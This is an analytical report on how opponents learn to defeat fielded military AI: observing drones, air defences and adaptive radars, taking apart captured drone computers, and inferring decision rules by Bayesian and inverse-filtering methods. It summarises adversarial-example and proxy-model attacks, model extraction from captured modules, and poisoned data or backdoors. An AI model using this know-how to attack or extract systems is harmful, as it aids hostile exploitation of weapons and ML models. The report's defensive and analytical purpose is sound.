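# How opponents learn to defeat military AI systems in use

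## Fielded military AI and the opponents who watch it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to recognise targets, time missile launches, jam radars and sort intelligence. Enemies can watch most of these systems in use and study every strike or interception. Armies studied each other's weapons this way long before computers. In the Second World War, the Allied and Axis powers kept building radars, devices to defeat them, and better radars to overcome those devices. Whether machine learning systems will follow the same pattern, and how fast, matters to anyone who buys them or plans a war around them.

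In this report, the owner is the side that fields the AI system, whether that side is attacking or defending, and the opponent is the side that faces it. Familiarity is what the opponent has learned about the system's behaviour from seeing it used. Erosion is the loss of military effect that this familiarity causes. A countermeasure is any device, tactic or change of behaviour that reduces the system's effect, such as a jammer or a habit of driving only at night.

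### Four kinds of system in use

Target recognition on drones is the form of military AI that soldiers meet most often. A small attack drone normally depends on a radio link to its pilot, and jamming tends to cut that link just before impact. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle on the screen, onboard software can take over, tracking the vehicle across video frames and steering the drone into it without further instruction. In 2025 the US Defense Department ordered about 33,000 such guidance kits for Ukraine from the company Auterion. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists greater autonomy as one way drones now get past jamming.

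Automated air defence is much older. The American Patriot system can detect an incoming missile, classify it and launch an interceptor with very little human input. Engineers wrote Patriot's original rules by hand, so it is automation more than AI in the current sense. It still belongs in this report because an opponent who studies a fixed set of rules faces a similar task whether programmers wrote the rules or a computer derived them from data. Much of the wartime evidence also comes from such systems. In Ukraine, for example, Russian Iskander missiles changed their flight paths to get past Patriots.

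The public knows least about adaptive radar and jamming equipment, whose performance militaries keep secret. An older jammer carries a library of known enemy radars with a prepared response to each, so it responds poorly or not at all to a radar missing from the library. An adaptive jammer analyses the unfamiliar signal and works out a response in flight. In 2018 the US Navy hired Northrop Grumman to write machine-learning software that would do this on the Navy's EA-18G Growler jamming aircraft.

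Decision-support software helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons itself. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, which all US combatant commands now use, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals; in 2024, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. A person checks the label, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was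 possible before.

### What a model is, and how much an opponent can know about it

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image recognition model, for example, takes in pixels and produces a label with a confidence score. To set the weights, a computer runs through a large set of examples, called training data, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the right answers. Owners of military systems usually freeze the weights after training, so the same input gives the same output until the next update. This makes the system testable, but it also gives an opponent time to learn how the system responds.

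The decision rule is the whole mapping from what a system senses to what it does, which machine-learning papers call a policy. It includes more than the model. For example, an air-defence battery might fire only when the confidence score passes 0.9 and the object is heading for a defended site. Both conditions are part of its decision rule, although neither is in the model's weights. With Maven, the rule also includes the decisions of people, which depend on their habits and orders. An opponent wants to know which trucks get hit and which drive on, and the weights are useful but not essential for working that out.

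An attacker with white-box knowledge knows all of a model's internals, including its weights, while one with black-box knowledge knows none of them. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much this difference affects an attack. They trained a small image classifier that labelled 73 per cent of its test pictures correctly, where random guessing among the ten categories would have scored 10 per cent. Using the model's weights, they computed slight alterations to the pictures that cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. They then simulated an attacker who lacked the weights and the training data and guessed the model's design wrongly. This attacker collected its own data, trained a proxy model (a stand-in for the real one) and used it to compute alterations that still cut the real model's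 accuracy to 18 per cent.

Keeping the model secret therefore gained the defender ten percentage points. But the attacker in the experiment had the advantage of being able to alter pixels directly, which an army hiding a truck from a satellite cannot do. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such attacks are hard to design and deploy in the field, and that an opponent often has cheaper and more effective methods that involve no machine learning. They also expect real opponents to have a level of knowledge between white-box and black-box.

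### The argument in four premises

The claim that use wears out a military AI system is really a chain of four claims:

1. Use reveals behaviour. When the system operates, the opponent can see at least some of what it does.
2. What is revealed can be learned. The opponent can get from scattered observations to a usable picture of the decision rule.
3. What is learned can be turned into a countermeasure that works in the field.
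4. Countermeasures arrive faster than the owner can renew the system.

Erosion follows only if all four premises hold, which is a demanding condition. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 0.8 in a particular case, and each later one 0.8 given those before it, should give the conclusion a probability of 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent.

An episode from Ukraine illustrates all but the last premise. In *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies*, Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, describes how Russian forces responded very quickly when Ukraine began sending interceptor drones against Russian drones. They studied videos of the interceptors on social media, then flew their own drones higher, painted them to be harder to spot, and equipped them to detect and dodge interceptors. However, pilots on the ground steered most of the early interceptors, so the Russians were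 learning the habits of a weapon and its crews, and a trained model would not necessarily have been as easy to predict.

Each premise can fail. Iran could map where American bombs fell, but it could not see the yellow boxes that analysts rejected. A decision rule is hard to infer from its positive results alone. An opponent may also understand a system perfectly and still be unable to counter it, like a tank crew that knows exactly how a missile homes in but cannot outrun it.

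The fourth premise is about pace. Opponents in a long war go through an adaptation cycle: one side fields a capability, the other counters it, and the first side responds. Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, describes how each side's solution to its own problem becomes the enemy's problem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine are bringing in new unmanned systems and countermeasures at unprecedented speed. But a fast cycle does not by itself favour the opponent. Zhang and colleagues draw on the radar contest of the Second World War to break the owner's response into steps: recognising that a capability no longer works, taking it out of use, and issuing a replacement. For an AI system, they estimate days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to load new software, and weeks to train people in new procedures. They give no figure for noticing the problem, because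 that depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, and statistical alarms. They think that once the owner has spotted a trick, updating the model against that one trick is often trivial. If they are right, the fourth premise is most likely to hold where the owner is slow to notice a problem.

### Erosion and other ways to lose an edge

Systems become less effective for many reasons, and most of them are not erosion, which comes from the opponent's familiarity with the system. A loss is not erosion if it would have happened without the opponent ever seeing the system used.

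Distribution shift is a change in a system's inputs that lowers its performance, whether or not anyone intends it. Even without an opponent, a model trained on images of green fields may do badly in snow, and the remedy is more training data with snow in it. Opponents can also cause a shift on purpose, and this is a countermeasure when they base it on what they have seen of the system.

An opponent may also build an equal system. *War and Technology* (2007), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, holds that technological superiority rarely lasts because the enemy captures and copies any weapon used in war. The owner then loses its lead, though its system works as well as before. Writers on innovation often treat imitating a technology and learning to counter it as the same thing. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues, according to a summary in The Signal (2025),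 that militaries do both so quickly that the benefit of having a new technology first soon disappears. Only countering erodes the system's effectiveness, so an owner who responds to imitation by changing the system's behaviour is addressing a problem the system does not have.

A battery with no interceptors left can't defend anything, however good its software. This loss counts as erosion only if the opponent's familiarity with the system caused the shortage, for example if the opponent noticed that the battery fires at anything on a certain course and sent cheap decoys to empty it.

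An opponent who breaks into a network and copies a system's weights gains white-box knowledge of it, even if the system has never been used. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, list stolen and corrupted data among the new weaknesses of AI-dependent forces, and CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) adds poisoned training data and planted backdoors. Keeping a system out of use until war prevents none of these attacks. A military can also lose the use of a system because it stops trusting it, even if the opponent has not learned how to defeat it. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and after the second, according to CNAS, the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

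Roque uses the term "adversarial invalidation" for any method that an antagonist has undermined or counteracted so that it is less useful. The idea is close to erosion but broader, because it includes cases where the enemy's next generation of equipment happens to make yours irrelevant.

In practice the causes arrive together. Take a drone that picks out trucks by itself and hits on 60 flights in 100 in October. In November snow falls, the enemy hangs nets over half the roads, and the rate drops to 30. Suppose the owner has kept records by road, with equal numbers of flights over each sort, and finds 45 hits per 100 where there are no nets and 15 where there are. Winter then explains the fall from 60 to 45, which is distribution shift. The nets explain the other 15 points of the overall drop. (Even this is rough. The enemy will have netted the roads it cares about most, and those may differ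 in other ways.)

Whether the 15 points lost to netting count as erosion depends on why the enemy hung the nets. Both armies in Ukraine have put up nets and metal grids against drones of every kind, and a net stops a hand-steered drone as well as an AI-guided one. If hand-steered drones lose just as much on the netted roads, the enemy was probably responding to drones in general and would have hung the nets even if this model had never flown. If the nets went up only where this model had been attacking, or were set at the angle at which its software makes it dive, the loss is erosion. The winter share also becomes erosion once drivers notice that snow-covered trucks survive and start whitewashing the rest, because they are then exploiting what they have learned about the system.

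### Luttwak's argument that success shortens a weapon's life

The strategist Edward Luttwak gave the best-known reason to expect military systems to lose effectiveness, and the best systems to lose it soonest. *Strategy* (Luttwak 1989), a pair of lectures at Yale, sets out the general idea, derived from Clausewitz, that action in conflict turns into its opposite once it passes a culminating point. *The Paradoxes of War*, Reason's review of Luttwak's 1987 book, notes that the same logic underlies the contest of measures and countermeasures around new weapons. An opponent has limited engineers and money, and puts them where its losses are worst. The most successful weapon therefore draws the most effort against it, which tends to produce a countermeasure sooner. A mediocre weapon may stay somewhat useful for years because nobody has bothered to counter it. *The paradoxical logic of strategy*,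 Warbird Forum's notes on the book, reproduces the resulting advice to the weapon's owner that prudence demands a variety of second-best equipment alongside the best, although scientists and engineers will seldom see the point of it.

The argument depends on the opponent being free to shift its effort. Echevarria disputes this in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?* (2010), a US Army War College monograph. He writes that change is arguably as hard for America's opponents as for America, because it runs against their traditions and because they have other rivals to consider. He also denies that war has a paradoxical logic, and argues that Luttwak's paradoxes are ordinary trade-offs under risk. His point about change counts against the idea he was attacking, that American strength in conventional war pushes enemies into guerrilla war. It applies less to countermeasures, because an army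 can repaint a drone without giving up its way of fighting.

A falling hit count is weak evidence that a weapon is losing effectiveness unless one also knows what the opponent gave up to bring the count down. In *Strategy*, Luttwak (2002) asked an audience to imagine a magical antitank weapon that no countermeasure can defeat. The effect, he said, will be "no more tanks". The weapon then destroys nothing, and anyone who judges it by its kills will conclude that it has stopped working, when it has driven the enemy's armour off the field.

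Some successful weapons have lasted. Few have drawn more effort to defeat them than the small drone, yet Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported in July that no army had found a weapon that stops it. By then, Ukrainian strikes far behind the front had forced Russia to overhaul its air defences, with a promise of a new layered system by November. This conflicts with Luttwak only if "the drone" is one weapon. Its makers keep changing the radios, guidance and airframes, so a given version can become useless while drones as a class keep sinking ships and burning refineries. For an AI system, the corresponding unit is the software version, which the owner can replace without building a new aircraft.

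## What an opponent can observe when a system is used

Using a military AI system reveals its behaviour to an opponent, though this is less obvious for software in a distant headquarters than for a weapon that explodes in front of the enemy. An opponent can intercept a system's radio and radar signals, watch it in combat, inspect what it hit, note when and where its owner uses it, take captured examples apart, and read whatever the owner publishes. An opponent watching from outside sees only what the system has done so far, but examining a captured example can also reveal what else it can do.

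### Radio and radar signals

A radar must transmit to work, and an aircraft can normally detect the radar long before the radar detects the aircraft. The pulse weakens on the way out and the echo weakens again on the way back, so each doubling of the distance cuts the signal reaching the aircraft to a quarter but the echo reaching the radar to a sixteenth. Warning receivers on aircraft and ships measure a radar's frequency, pulse rate and direction, and identify its type from a library of known radars.

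Signals can also expose part of the decision rule. When a radar stops sweeping the sky and holds its beam on one aircraft, its crew learns that the system has singled them out, and roughly at what range. Newer radars are harder to read because they can change frequency at random with every pulse and spread the same energy over longer, weaker pulses. Older warning receivers are close to useless against them. An adaptive jammer can't conceal its signal this way from the radar it is jamming, because the signal has to reach that radar to work, so the radar's operators can record every response the jammer makes.

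An autonomous drone may send no radio signals, and that absence can help an opponent identify it as autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that about six Russian Molniya drones flew together at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 without sending any radio signals. Ukrainian investigators also found no antennas for contact with an operator, and took both facts as evidence that the drones were choosing targets themselves. They could learn little from either fact about how the drones chose.

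Owners who want to know how their drones perform have to give up some radio silence. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) quotes Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Russian drone developer TsKBR, as saying that Ukraine fits Starlink satellite terminals to its American-made Hornet attack drones to watch them work. If he is right, Ukraine is collecting the data it needs to improve the drones, but over a link that Russia can look for.

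### Combat behaviour and results

Kuzyakin has also said that the Hornet drone has a starting point, a direction and a distance to fly, but not its coordinates. When it reaches the right road, it turns and follows the route already in its map. It then switches on its recognition software and searches for the types of object in its database. An opponent who could confirm this would know where the drone searches and when it starts. However, Kuzyakin offered no evidence, and he was trying to dispel what he considered a myth about clever AI.

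Opponents often see the results of an attack better than the side that launched it. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted New York Times feature, describes a Ukrainian crew attacking a warehouse where they believed a Russian drone team was hiding. They used a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that can finish an attack without its pilot. It lost its radio link on the way down and hit an outer wall. A second drone filmed the explosion, but the Ukrainians could not tell whether they had hurt anyone, while any Russians inside would have known at once.

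Opponents have a much harder time observing when a system rejects a target. A truck driver who arrives safely does not know whether a drone examined the truck and rejected it or no drone was there.

In air defence, by contrast, the opponent supplies the inputs. It knows what it launched, how high and along which route, and it may receive video from its own drone until interception. It can therefore test an air-defence battery by varying one thing at a time and seeing what gets through.

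### Patterns of use and the F-117

An opponent can count a system's flights without having access to it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites a post of 16 May 2025 by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, about the V2U, a Russian attack drone that searches for targets by itself. He reported that it was flying 30 to 50 sorties a day in three areas of the front. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details from captured examples more than three weeks later.

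The American F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, is the standard example of a good weapon defeated because of its owner's habits. At about 8.15 p.m. on 27 March 1999, a battery of the Yugoslav army's 250th Air Defence Missile Brigade shot one down near the Serbian village of Buđanovci. It used an S-125, a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s. Nobody disputes this much. The pilot ejected, an American team rescued him eight hours later, and a museum in Belgrade displays parts of the wreck.

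How the battery shot down the F-117 is less certain. The usual explanation is that F-117s had flown much the same routes on earlier nights, so the Yugoslavs knew roughly where to wait. American officers and analysts offered this explanation after the loss, along with others, such as that jamming aircraft were too far away to help. The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, has said that it transmitted only briefly, moved often, and used a long-wavelength search radar, against which stealth shaping works less well. All of this rests on accounts given afterwards by participants who had reputations to protect.

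The short time available limits how much of the shootdown the routes can explain. NATO had started bombing on 24 March, so Yugoslav observers had three nights at most to notice a pattern. That may be enough to learn a route, but hardly enough to learn anything subtler. Yugoslav forces shot down no other F-117 in the war.

If the routes did matter, the Yugoslavs had learned the habits of mission planners rather than a property of the aircraft. The case involves no AI, but planning software could make the same mistake more consistently than people do. An ordinary optimiser given the same targets and threat map each night will return the same route unless someone has built in variation.

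### What owners publish

Companies need customers, and governments need to justify spending, so both describe their systems in public. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics let a writer watch tests of its Underdog module, which steers a drone into a target after the pilot has selected it. *Ukranian Drones* reports that the module could take over from 400 metres away in early versions and from 2,000 metres in the fifth. It also reports that the tests took place in daylight, against a slow vehicle with no traffic around it and nothing blocking the camera's view. A Russian engineer could use this to list conditions to try against the module, such as smoke or a crowded road, although the company may have dealt with some of them since.

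Announcements can also disclose what data a model is trained on. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine to train AI for drones. An opponent can guess from this which landscapes and vehicles the models will handle best, but not the final decision rule. Publicity is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for finding answers, and companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

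### What the Bruneval raid added

By late 1941 British scientists knew from aerial photographs and decrypted German messages that a radar named Würzburg was helping to guide night fighters to British bombers, but they did not know enough about how it worked to counter it. On the night of 27 February 1942, British paratroopers landed near a Würzburg on a clifftop at Bruneval in northern France. An RAF technician and engineers took the set apart during the fighting, and the raiders left by sea with its main components and a captured German radar technician.

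The components showed that Würzburg crews could tune their sets over a wide range of frequencies, which made them hard to jam with the methods Britain was then using. Britain might have missed this by listening alone, because a radar that always transmits on one frequency gives no sign that it can use others. Captured equipment can also reveal a reserve mode, a way of operating that the owner keeps unused until war, even if enemy receivers have never detected it.

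What the British learned from the raid contributed to two countermeasures, Window and Carpet. Window was strips of foil that filled a radar screen with false echoes, and RAF bombers first used it over Hamburg in July 1943. Carpet was a jammer that crews could tune to Würzburg's frequencies, and Allied bombers carried it from late 1943. Window already existed when the raid took place, and the captured parts confirmed that it was the right countermeasure. The British waited another 17 months to use it, partly because they feared Germany would copy the idea.

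German forces responded to the raid by putting barbed wire around their Würzburg stations, which made the stations easier to spot from the air.

### AI drones in enemy hands

An army that faces attack drones does not need a raid like Bruneval to capture the enemy's model, because each drone carries the model to the other side and warheads sometimes fail. If one V2U in twenty did not explode, 40 sorties a day would leave two largely intact drones on the ground every day.

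Ukraine has published a good deal about what it finds. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) relays its account of the V2U, which runs on a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial module for robots and machine vision. The V2U carries only one satellite-navigation receiver. It probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, which also describes a modem with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card. Later in June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described a Jetson computer in a modified Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed drone. Its experts noted "potential AI capabilities", but UNITED24 Media's report on their analysis, *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, presents the AI as fact.

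The experts' caution is sensible, because a Jetson is a general-purpose computer. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, treats the module as a strong sign that the missile uses AI. The module shows that the missile could run a model, but not which model or for what purpose, and an opponent needs to know both to defeat the missile.

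The Zaporizhzhia wreckage revealed much more. One of the Molniya drones exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed three people, and others came down largely intact. Ukrainian officials said the Jetson in the drone that struck was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, where its software was reportedly meant to identify propane tanks, but that the drone failed to get around a nearby building.

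Analysis of this kind is now routine. Матюшенко's *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА* describes a visit to a Ukrainian electronic-warfare workshop where specialists almost constantly study the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones. By November 2026 Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, could describe what some of the software does. It can direct a drone to find a railway line, follow it, identify a train and attack the locomotive, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*. Ukrainian intelligence also tracks changes between versions. In October it found that Russia had upgraded the Geran-4's optical navigation, according to Lrytas' *Grėsmingos technologijų lenktynės* (2026).

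Russian engineers do the same with Ukrainian drones. *Ukranian Drones* cites two Russian intelligence reports on the Bumblebee, one of them based on a damaged example from the front. That report praised the chips and motherboard, noted faults typical of a prototype, and predicted more uses for the technology.

Russia's boldest claim dates from December 2026, when Kuzyakin told the state agency TASS that his engineers had opened up the "brains" of a Ukrainian Hornet drone. According to his description in Миронов's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026), the engineers put the drone's computer into a simulated flight and had it carry out missions and detect and destroy targets until they understood how it worked. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) reports that they also gained access to software protocols, libraries and data. The method is plausible, but the claim rests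 on Kuzyakin's word alone, and he has shown no technical evidence.

None of these accounts shows that either side has recovered a working model. The Ukrainian experts described images, code and target categories, but did not mention weights or any test of the recogniser. However, an unencrypted computer that could recognise propane tanks must have stored the weights, so the experts may well have had access to the model. Their silence on this is weak evidence either way. Ukraine publishes many of its findings on War&Sanctions, a portal meant to expose foreign suppliers, so one would expect it to list parts. An agency that had extracted a useful model would also have good reason not to disclose it, since the news would prompt Russia to replace the model.

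### Encryption and anti-tamper protection

An owner can encrypt the stored model so that reading it requires a secret key. Anti-tamper measures are meant to protect the key, or the whole computer, from a captor. With secure boot, the processor starts only software that has the owner's digital signature, which makes it harder to load a program that copies out the memory. A casing can contain fine wires, so that drilling through them erases the key. A drone's crew can load the key just before launch into memory that keeps data only while it has power, so that an unexploded drone loses the key when its battery dies.

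Nvidia's Jetson Orin supports secure boot and disk encryption, but the builders of the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did not use a protection that the hardware already had. They may have been in a hurry or considered an experimental model not worth protecting.

Even good encryption leaves the model's weights unprotected in flight, because the drone has to decrypt them into working memory to use them. Someone who recovers a drone with its power still on may be able to copy the weights. Laboratories can also sometimes recover an encryption key by measuring a chip's power consumption or radio emissions while it runs.

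A captor may not need the weights. If the module still starts, engineers can feed it pictures and record which ones it marks as targets, which is in effect what Kuzyakin says his team did. Encryption alone does not prevent this. The owner would need a key that expires after the mission, or a module that runs only in its own airframe. Even then, the captor would have the camera and could measure how well it works at dusk or through smoke.

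Protection also has drawbacks. An erasing mechanism that reacts to a hard knock can disable a good drone before launch, and crews must handle keys correctly under fire. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. Managing a separate key for each module is a large job, but if they all shared one key, an opponent who extracted it once would expose the whole fleet.

### Which systems are most exposed

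The table ranks the four kinds of system by how much an opponent can learn from ordinary wartime use. The order is a judgement, and the two middle rows could change places.

| System | What the opponent can observe | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with an onboard model | Flight path, hits and misses, the computer itself | High, since it flies to the opponent and does not return |
| Automated air defence | Radar signals, launches, which of the opponent's own missiles and drones got through | Low to moderate, since it normally stays behind the front |
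| Adaptive radar or jammer on an aircraft | The signal, and how it changes in response to the opponent's | Low, since the aircraft normally returns |
| Decision-support software | Strikes that people have already approved | Very low, since it runs on distant servers |

Air defence ranks above jammers in exposure because the opponent can choose what to send at it and repeatedly attacks fixed defended sites. But a jammer that flew every night against the same radar crews could easily be more exposed than a battery that seldom fires.

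Strikes planned with a tool such as Maven may show a pattern, for example a preference for certain vehicles, but the opponent can't tell how much of it comes from the software and how much from the people who approve the targets. Outsiders know about Maven mostly from what Americans have published.

### When the opponent cannot tell why

Many outcomes have several possible causes, which is a serious objection to the premise. If a battery lets a drone fly past, its radar may have missed the drone, or its software may have classed the drone as harmless or as heading somewhere unimportant. The launcher may have been empty, the crew may have held fire, or another battery may have been assigned the drone. All of these look the same to the attacker, but only the two software explanations involve the model or the rules built around it.

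Video of a failed attack does not always show why it failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris. The software may have mistaken the debris for the target, or the guidance may have failed. Human error is also possible, since Western experts doubted at the time how automated the Lancet was. Ukrainian crews would have reason to pile up more debris if it attracted the drone, but not if the guidance failed.

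An opponent can exploit a pattern in a system's behaviour without knowing its cause. If ten drones in a row fly safely down a valley, a planner will send the eleventh the same way, whether the reason is a hill, a software threshold or an empty launcher. But the route can become unsafe overnight. If the reason was an empty launcher and it has since been resupplied, it will shoot down the eleventh drone, and the planner will not know what changed.

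Captured hardware removes much of the doubt about what a system was targeting. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia concluded from the code on the drone's Jetson module that it had been aiming at the propane tanks and missed. Without the module, they would have known only that a drone blew up beside a petrol station, and might reasonably have concluded that it was aiming at the building or at the people outside. A strike planned with Maven leaves no such module in the crater for an Iranian officer to examine.

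## Working out a system's decision rule from its behaviour

An opponent who has logged which drones an air-defence battery fired at and which flew past still has to work out the battery's rule for firing. The second premise of the erosion argument is that opponents can do this from scattered observations. A rough rule is enough if it predicts how the battery will respond to the next raid.

### Updating beliefs over candidate rules

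Suppose the opponent thinks the battery follows one of two rules for slow, low-flying drones. Under rule A the battery engages them 80 per cent of the time, and under rule B 50 per cent. The opponent has no reason to favour either rule, so its starting odds are 1 to 1. It sends ten of these drones, and the battery engages eight.

Using Bayes' theorem, the opponent multiplies its odds in favour of A, after each drone, by the probability of the outcome under A divided by its probability under B. An engagement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A drone that flies past unharmed multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Eight engagements and two drones that flew past give 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9, so the odds are now about 6.9 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 87 per cent.

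Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to calculate how many drones a given level of confidence takes. An engagement adds ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 to the log of the odds, and a miss subtracts 0.92. If rule A is the true one, the average gain per drone is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.19 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, or about 16 drones.

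That figure can vary considerably by chance. Thirteen engagements in 16 approaches give odds of 29 to 1, but twelve give only 7 to 1. If the system follows rule A, the probability of at least thirteen engagements is about 60 per cent.

Errors in observation slow learning more than one might expect. If the opponent misjudges one outcome in five, perhaps because it counts some crashed drones as shot down by the battery, it will record engagements 68 per cent of the time under rule A (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and still 50 per cent under rule B. The information per drone falls to about 0.066 nats, so the opponent now needs about 45 drones to reach odds of 20 to 1.

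The opponent learns even more slowly when the situations that distinguish the two rules are rare. If the rules differ only for slow, low drones, and only one drone in ten flies that way, the opponent learns nothing from the other nine. It then needs 160 approaches with perfect observation and about 450 with noisy observation. An opponent who already suspects where the rules differ can avoid this delay by sending only slow, low drones.

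Similar rules are also hard to tell apart. It takes about 116 drones to distinguish an 80 per cent rule from a 70 per cent rule, although a planner who confuses the two will make only a small error.

All these figures assume that each approach is an independent trial. Ten drones that arrive in the same half-hour, while the same crew is reloading the same launcher, are worth closer to one observation than ten. The figures also assume that the true rule is on the opponent's list. The battery might instead follow an unlisted rule C and engage whatever is heading for the power station. If eight of the ten drones happened to be flying that way, the opponent will come to believe in rule A and then misjudge a raid on the airfield. More data of the same sort won't help, because the odds will move towards whichever of A and B is less wrong.

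### Estimating what a radar has worked out

An adaptive radar gives an opponent more evidence about its decision rule than a battery that only fires or holds fire. It changes its waveform, or the share of time its beam spends on each aircraft, according to what it has received, and the aircraft can record those changes. Much of the research on what an opponent can infer from them is by Vikram Krishnamurthy, an engineer at Cornell University, and various colleagues.

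*Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) begins with how a drone can estimate a radar's estimate of the drone's position. The drone knows its own position. The radar measures that position with some error, and its tracking software combines the measurement with the previous estimate. The radar then acts on the new estimate, for example by pointing its beam, and the drone observes that action with some error. The drone has to infer the radar's estimate from the action it observes.

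In the simplest case, the radar's tracker is a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new measurement with the running estimate according to how reliable each is. The filter's uncertainty depends on the equations of motion and the typical size of the errors, not on the particular measurements. An opponent who knows the equations and error sizes can therefore calculate the radar's uncertainty in advance and has only its estimate left to work out. The opponent can do this by running a second Kalman filter on the radar's actions, which takes no more computation than the radar needed.

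An opponent needs far more data to learn about a system from its actions than from its measurements. Krishnamurthy calculated how well an opponent could estimate a radar's sensor gain, a number that governs its accuracy. For four values of the gain, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have (the Cramér–Rao bound) was between 22 and 73 times higher for someone watching the radar's actions than for someone with its measurements. Variance is normally inversely proportional to the number of observations, so the watcher would need roughly 22 to 73 times as many to estimate the gain equally well.

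The same work describes a much worse case, in which one side learns a fixed quantity only from noisy observations of the other side's estimates, and the other side bases its estimates partly on the first side's. With n observations, the variance falls as n^(−1/3) instead of 1/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many observations instead of ten times as many. Even the slightest noise causes this slowdown, but only when there is such a feedback loop and the first side has no other source of information. When both sides also take their own measurements, the variance falls at the normal rate and is only twice as high as usual.

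These calculations depend on knowing the radar's equations. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in counter-adversarial systems* (2025), extends the method to nonlinear systems, but many of its filters still assume that each side has a perfect model of the system. Others learn the model from data as they run, which is closer to a real opponent's position. In simulations, some of the more elaborate filters did better than simple ones even when they assumed the wrong tracking method.

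A radar's detection threshold is part of its decision rule, like the 0.9 confidence score of the battery described earlier. In *Inverse Quickest Change Detection*, Baba, Mishra and colleagues (2026) simulated a target that tries to infer when a radar has detected it. After each measurement, the radar updates the probability that something has entered its area, and it declares a detection once that probability passes the threshold. The target knows when it entered, so it can simulate the radar. It ran 700 simulated copies, each with a different guess at the threshold, and gave more weight to the copies that best matched the emissions it picked up. Its estimate of the threshold was typically within about 8 per cent of the true value. It recognised that the radar had detected it almost as quickly as a target that already knew the threshold.

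Baba and colleagues then made the target unsure how the radar's measurements behave and how its emissions change when it detects something. They gave the target 216 candidate models to weigh by Bayes' theorem, the same calculation as for rules A and B but on a larger scale. The target did nearly as well as a fully informed one, while a target that committed to a single wrong model took noticeably longer. However, the list contained values close to the truth. The radar's average signal after the target arrived was 1.1, and the list included 1.0 and 1.25. An opponent whose list omits the right kind of radar has the same problem as the one who never considered rule C.

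### Testing whether a radar pursues a fixed objective

An opponent who knows what a radar is optimising can predict its response to a manoeuvre that nobody has tried yet. Inferring a system's objective from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) did this in *Identifying Cognitive Radars* with revealed preference, a test economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases at different prices fit any stable set of tastes.

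For a radar, the opponent's manoeuvres set the prices. For example, an opponent might fly two drones, each recording the share of time the beam spends on it. A drone's "price" is how precisely the radar can already predict its path, so a drone that swerves a lot has a low price. Each drone's price is multiplied by its share of beam time, and the sum for the two drones cannot exceed a fixed limit, set here at 1.

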